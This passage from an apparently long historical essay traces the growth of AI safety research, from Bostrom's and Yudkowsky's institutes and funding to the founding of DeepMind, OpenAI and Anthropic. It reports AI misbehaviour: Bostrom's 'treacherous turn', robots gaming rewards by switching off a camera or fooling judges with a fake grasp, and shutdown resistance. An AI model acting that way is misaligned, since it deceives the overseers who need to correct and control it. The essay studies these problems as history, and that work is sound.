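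The interim report hardly explains why. The closest it comes is mentioning that AI scientists found the pace of progress somewhat disappointing, which is a reason to expect dangerous machines later but not to expect them to be safe. Some members also wanted research to define "intelligence explosion" more clearly and estimate how likely one was. That request was sensible, but it fits poorly with the advice to reassure the public.

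The panel did agree with the worriers on one practical point, the need for better methods of understanding and verifying what complex systems might do, so as to reduce unexpected behaviour. Its members also discussed malicious software that might one day study its victims over a long period before acting, although they knew of no such attack. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, traces that long-running study of AI's effects on society back to the panel.

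Bart Selman, the other chair, later wrote in *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides for a talk, that members had noticed that the warnings came from outside AI and thought them too alarmist. Five years later, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception was finally starting to work.

### *Superintelligence* and the open letter

In 2010, Goertzel had complained that nobody had set out the whole argument in one place. Bostrom did so in *Superintelligence* (2014), though much of the book was familiar to readers of his papers. He also gave the name "treacherous turn" to the moment when a machine that behaved well while it was weak becomes strong enough to stop behaving well.

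Bostrom divided the possible remedies into limiting what a machine can do and shaping its goals. Builders might confine the machine or install tripwires that shut it down if it behaves suspiciously. He thought such limits could be useful for a while but doubted that they would hold a superintelligence forever, so its builders would have to give it good goals before it became powerful. *Superintelligence* opens with a fable on this point, which Ough (2025) retells in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*. Some sparrows look for an owl's egg so that they can raise an owl to help them build nests. A one-eyed sparrow named Scronkfinkle wants to learn how to tame owls first, and the others ignore him.

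The book became a bestseller, and Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it publicly. Ough reports in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, called it "the best thing I've seen" on the subject. The timing helped, because neural networks had been improving rapidly for two years and readers could see the progress. Burden and his co-authors say only that the publicity may have contributed to the later growth in research and funding. Selman's slides are another reason for caution, since he gave the main credit to the technology.

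In January 2015 a new organisation, the Future of Life Institute, held a conference in Puerto Rico and published an open letter. More than 150 people originally signed it, including Musk, the physicist Stephen Hawking, the founders of DeepMind, and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the leading AI textbook. The letter recommends research to make AI systems robust and beneficial, so that they do what people want. It does not mention extinction. The physicist Max Tegmark had circulated it to find common ground between people who feared superintelligence and researchers such as Oren Etzioni, a member of the 2009 panel, who felt that the media were giving the field a bad name.

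A research plan attached to the letter divided the work into four areas.

- **Verification:** did the builders make the system correctly?
- **Validity:** did they make the right system?
- **Security:** can outsiders manipulate it?
- **Control:** if the builders got it wrong, can they still fix it?

The first two correspond closely to Yudkowsky's technical and philosophical failures, and the last is the problem of Omohundro's chess robot resisting being turned off. But an engineer could recognise all four from work on aircraft or banking software, so researchers could work on them without believing in an intelligence explosion.

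Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research that same month. Ough calls his donation the first major funding for work on AI safety. Much of the later money came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that Holden Karnofsky helped found. Karnofsky had criticised the Singularity Institute severely in 2012, but Open Philanthropy became one of its largest funders. These are some of the main sums that Sandberg and *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* list:

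| Period | Recipient | Source of money | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–2006 | Singularity Institute | Thiel (match) | up to $100,000 |
| 2006–2012 | Future of Humanity Institute | Martin School | £1.3 million |
| 2010–2011 | Singularity Institute | Tallinn and Evans (match) | up to $125,000 |
| 2012–2014 | Future of Humanity Institute | Martin School | £1.2 million |
| 2015 | Future of Humanity Institute researchers | Future of Life Institute | $1.8 million |
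| 2016 | MIRI | Open Philanthropy | $500,000 |
| 2017 | MIRI | Open Philanthropy | $3.75 million |
| 2017 | Future of Humanity Institute | Open Philanthropy | £1.6 million |
| 2018 | Future of Humanity Institute | Open Philanthropy | £13.3 million |
| 2020 | MIRI | Open Philanthropy | $7.7 million |

The Oxford institute grew to about 40 staff just before the pandemic. The 2018 grant alone was about five times what the Martin School had given the institute in nine years, but much of the money remained unspent because the Faculty of Philosophy restricted hiring.

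### Problems that researchers could test

Before 2014 most work on AI risk was theoretical. Sandberg recalls that AI practitioners doubted there was any real science in it, and that members of his institute began publishing at AI conferences partly in response. Machine learning researchers then started looking for the same dangers in existing systems.

An influential example is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues wrote while working mostly at Google and OpenAI. The paper uses a cleaning robot to illustrate its problems. A robot that earns points only for moving a box across a room may knock over a vase on the way, because breaking the vase loses it no points. One that earns points for seeing no mess may switch off its camera. These failures resemble Bostrom's calculator and Yudkowsky's smiling faces, but researchers could study them by building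 a simplified robot in a simulation, changing its reward and counting the broken vases.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues tested a way to teach an AI a goal that nobody had written down. According to Ough, Christiano and Leike had both spent time at the Oxford institute. The method repeats three steps.

1. A person watches two short clips of the program's behaviour and picks the better one.
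2. A second program learns to give each clip a score that fits the person's choices. If clip A scores r_A and clip B scores r_B, it predicts that the person will prefer A with probability 1/(1 + e^(r_B − r_A)). With equal scores this is 50 per cent, and if A scores one point more it is 73 per cent.
3. The first program practises whatever earns a high predicted score, which produces new clips to compare.

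After people had made about 900 comparisons between clips of its behaviour, a simulated robot learned to do backflips. Another was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera. This looked like grasping to the people judging the clips, so they approved. Yudkowsky had warned Hibbard about this kind of failure in 2006, and now researchers could produce it in a laboratory and try to prevent it. Companies later used versions of the method to train their chatbots.

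Researchers also divided the problem in two. Burden explains that outer alignment means rewarding the behaviour people want, and inner alignment means getting a system to pursue what the training rewards. The robot hand is an outer failure because the judges rewarded the wrong thing. The video-game program that ran past the coin is an inner failure because it pursued something else even though its trainers had rewarded the right thing.

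Some of the new researchers also questioned the older arguments. Ben Garfinkel, who worked at the Oxford institute, objected to inferring what engineers will build from what most possible designs have in common. In an example that Burden recounts, most ways of designing an aeroplane would leave at least one window open. With 100 windows, only one of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible arrangements has them all shut, yet engineers choose that one every time. Goertzel made a similar point about random minds. The objection is weaker when applied to a machine's goals, because engineers cannot yet inspect those as easily as they can check whether a window is open.

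### DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

Some of the people who heard the warnings founded AI companies. Shane Legg, who had argued with Yudkowsky about who would finish first, co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. They needed an investor who would take general AI seriously, and they thought of Thiel. *DeepMind and Google*, a magazine history of the company, recounts that Hassabis spent a year trying to get invited to speak at the Singularity Summit, mainly to get a minute with Thiel. millicosm writes in *Book Review*, a review of Sebastian Mallaby's book on DeepMind, that Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky, who then introduced them both to Thiel.

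Thiel supplied £1.4 million of DeepMind's first £2 million, according to *DeepMind and Google*. Tallinn's part was smaller than people sometimes suggest. In *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he corrected a commenter, saying that his fund had joined only the second and third funding rounds and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company.

DeepMind then influenced the founding of OpenAI. When Hassabis met Musk in 2012, Musk said that a colony on Mars might preserve human consciousness after a war or an asteroid strike. According to *The control key* (2023), Hassabis told him to add AI to his list of threats. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, and Musk did not want one company to control the technology. In May 2015 Altman wrote to him that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it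 first. They launched OpenAI with several researchers that December. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, adds that Altman had talked with Thiel about DeepMind's progress.

Altman's reasoning resembles Yudkowsky's old plan, but Altman had less reason to think his group could make the machine safe, because by then Yudkowsky had said that nobody knew how.

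The links to Anthropic are mostly through people and money. In May 2011 Dario Amodei joined a phone call at the start of an exchange between Karnofsky and Tallinn about the Singularity Institute's work. Amodei later worked at OpenAI, which received $30 million from Open Philanthropy in 2017 and gave Karnofsky a seat on its board. In 2021 Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI and started Anthropic, saying they wanted to put more emphasis on safety. Tallinn led its first funding round, of $124 million. Amodei had known about the institute's ideas for ten years by then, though none of this shows that they led him to found the company.

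### Did the warnings help start the race?

In February 2023, Sam Altman wrote approvingly on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate artificial general intelligence. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in it, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have enjoyed teasing a prominent critic of his company, but other sources support at least his claim about DeepMind's funding.

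One reply is that others would have built the technology anyway. Neural networks became powerful because of faster chips, larger datasets and decades of university research, none of which depended on Bostrom or Yudkowsky. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that convinced many researchers of the power of neural networks in 2012, came from a laboratory in Toronto. Google had its own neural network team before it bought DeepMind, and in 2017 its researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

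Large technology companies had mostly wanted better search, translation and advertising. In a Bloomberg interview quoted by Fortune (2025), Altman said it was "impossible to overstate how nonmainstream" general AI had been in 2014. That makes it more likely that the few investors and founders who took it seriously made a difference. *Book review*, a LessWrong discussion of Mallaby's book, seems to contradict him, since it says Thiel stopped investing in DeepMind by late 2012 because it had become too expensive and mainstream. Both can be partly true, because machine learning was already fashionable in 2012 but saying openly that you meant to build a machine as intelligent as a person was not.

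The warnings therefore probably affected who built advanced AI, and perhaps when, more than whether it was built. They had the most effect through OpenAI, whose decision to train ever larger language models led to ChatGPT in 2022 and made its competitors hurry. Nobody knows how much later this would have happened without OpenAI. Even a few years' delay might have mattered if safety researchers had used the time well, although many of them entered the field because of the same warnings.

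Each new company also added a competitor. OpenAI's founders were worried about DeepMind's sale, and Anthropic's founders about OpenAI. In the simplest version of the 2013 race model, with µ = 1, maximum enmity and no information about capabilities, going from one team to three raises the risk of disaster from zero to 67 per cent. The founders would answer that there would always have been more than one team, and that a careful competitor is better than a careless one. That may be right in any one case, but a founder who argues this has to be fairly sure that his company will stay more careful than the others, and competition makes it harder to stay careful.

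### Who founded AI safety?

People often credit Bostrom and Yudkowsky with founding AI safety. In its closing statement, quoted in 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI ‘Existential Risk’ Research Shuts Down*, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute listed AI alignment and AI governance among the ideas it helped to start. It also said that leading AI laboratories and government agencies now study topics that once had only a marginal place in a single philosophy department.

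Bostrom and Yudkowsky worked on the problem for more than ten years when it brought neither money nor prestige. They supplied much of the field's vocabulary, and their institutes trained or hired people who later held senior positions in it. Bostrom's Oxford institute started a programme on AI governance in 2017 under the political scientist Allan Dafoe, because a technical solution would not help if developers failed to use it. The programme became the institute's largest team and has been an independent organisation since 2021. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of the institute's administrators, had earlier helped set up a sister centre at Cambridge.

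But the central idea is much older. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, warned that people who use a machine they cannot effectively interrupt should be sure its purpose is the one they really want. He compared such machines to the magic in folk tales, which grants wishes exactly as people word them. His argument applies to any machine that acts too fast for people to stop it, even if it is not superintelligent.

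Engineers had also long studied dangerous software. Between 1985 and 1987, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, partly because its designers had replaced mechanical safety locks with faulty software. Investigations of such accidents taught engineers to look at the whole system, including the operators and the company's procedures. Within AI, Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni argued in *The First Law of Robotics* (1994) that software agents need limits on the side effects of their plans. For example, an agent that has to free disk space should not destroy files its owner needs. The vase example in the 2016 paper raises the same problem.

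Philosophers and computer scientists in machine ethics asked instead how a machine could make acceptable moral decisions in situations its designers had not foreseen. In 2009, Wallach and Allen published a book on artificial moral agents and wrote about the subject on a blog. They also followed the AAAI panel there, in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), so the groups knew of one another. Machine ethicists mostly studied machines of limited ability, such as care robots and weapons, and rarely asked what would happen if a machine could stop people from correcting it.

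Bostrom and Yudkowsky can fairly claim to have founded the organised study of extinction risk from AI. Modern AI safety also draws heavily on the study of unsafe machines, which they did not found. Sandberg similarly concedes that his institute was often not the only early group, and that its associates frequently did most of the work of building a field.

### The charge of ideology

Other critics object to the concern's origins. Many of its first supporters were transhumanists, who want to use technology to greatly extend human lives and abilities, and Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres trace the ambition to build general AI to a group of related ideologies, including transhumanism and longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future is a key moral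 priority. They connect these ideologies with twentieth-century eugenics and argue that talk of distant catastrophes and utopias distracts from the harm AI companies already do.

Torres, a former longtermist, also found an email that Bostrom sent to the Extropians list in 1996, when he was 23. In it Bostrom claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur to describe how most people would hear the claim. He published the email himself in January 2023, apologised and called it disgusting. Critics found the apology inadequate because he left open whether genes contribute to differences between groups. Oxford suspended him and investigated. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere.

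Transhumanism shaped some of the early arguments. Bostrom's 2002 definition of an existential risk includes a future in which people live on but never become posthuman, and someone who does not want a posthuman future has no reason to call that a disaster. His estimate of the lives lost through delay depends on filling the galaxies with people or simulations. But the argument that a powerful machine might kill everyone while pursuing a badly chosen goal does not depend on these assumptions. Wiener was not a transhumanist, and someone who cares only about people alive today still has reason to fear such a machine.

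The complaint about distraction is harder to judge. Attention and money are limited, so some of what went to extinction risk might otherwise have gone to reducing discrimination or improving working conditions. But methods for checking what a system has learned can help with both, and much of the money came from donors who specifically wanted to prevent catastrophes.

### The end of one institute and a new aim for the other

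The Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024. In 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy had stopped the institute from raising money or hiring, and in late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. Former staff blamed the faculty's bureaucracy. They invented a unit called "the Oxford", equal to 308 emails, the number needed to get one small grant into the institute's account after both the funder and the university had approved it.

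The institute was also hard to work with. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative", and Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021 with a letter criticising Bostrom's management. Oxford said only that it regularly reviews how best to organise its research. Bostrom told Ough that the university's stated reason was a lack of administrative capacity, and he denied that the 1996 email had played any part. Several of his colleagues moved to other organisations, and Armstrong co-founded a company that tries to make safe AI.

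MIRI survived but changed direction. It spent most of the 2010s on mathematical research into how a reliable intelligent agent might reason. In 2018 it decided to keep most new results private by default, in case they helped people build dangerous systems. By 2023 its leaders no longer expected technical research to succeed in time. In January 2024 the institute announced that it would put policy and public communication first and press for an international agreement to halt progress towards machines smarter than people. It also started a team to study how governments could make such an agreement work.

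Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the case to the public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. They put less weight on badly worded instructions than Bostrom had in 2002. They argue that developers now train AI systems instead of writing out their goals, so nobody chooses or fully understands the goals a system ends up with. The title expresses much more certainty than most AI researchers feel, though Yudkowsky and Soares limit the claim to superintelligence built with anything like present methods.

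They want an international authority to monitor powerful computers, and suggest that nobody be allowed to privately keep more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024.
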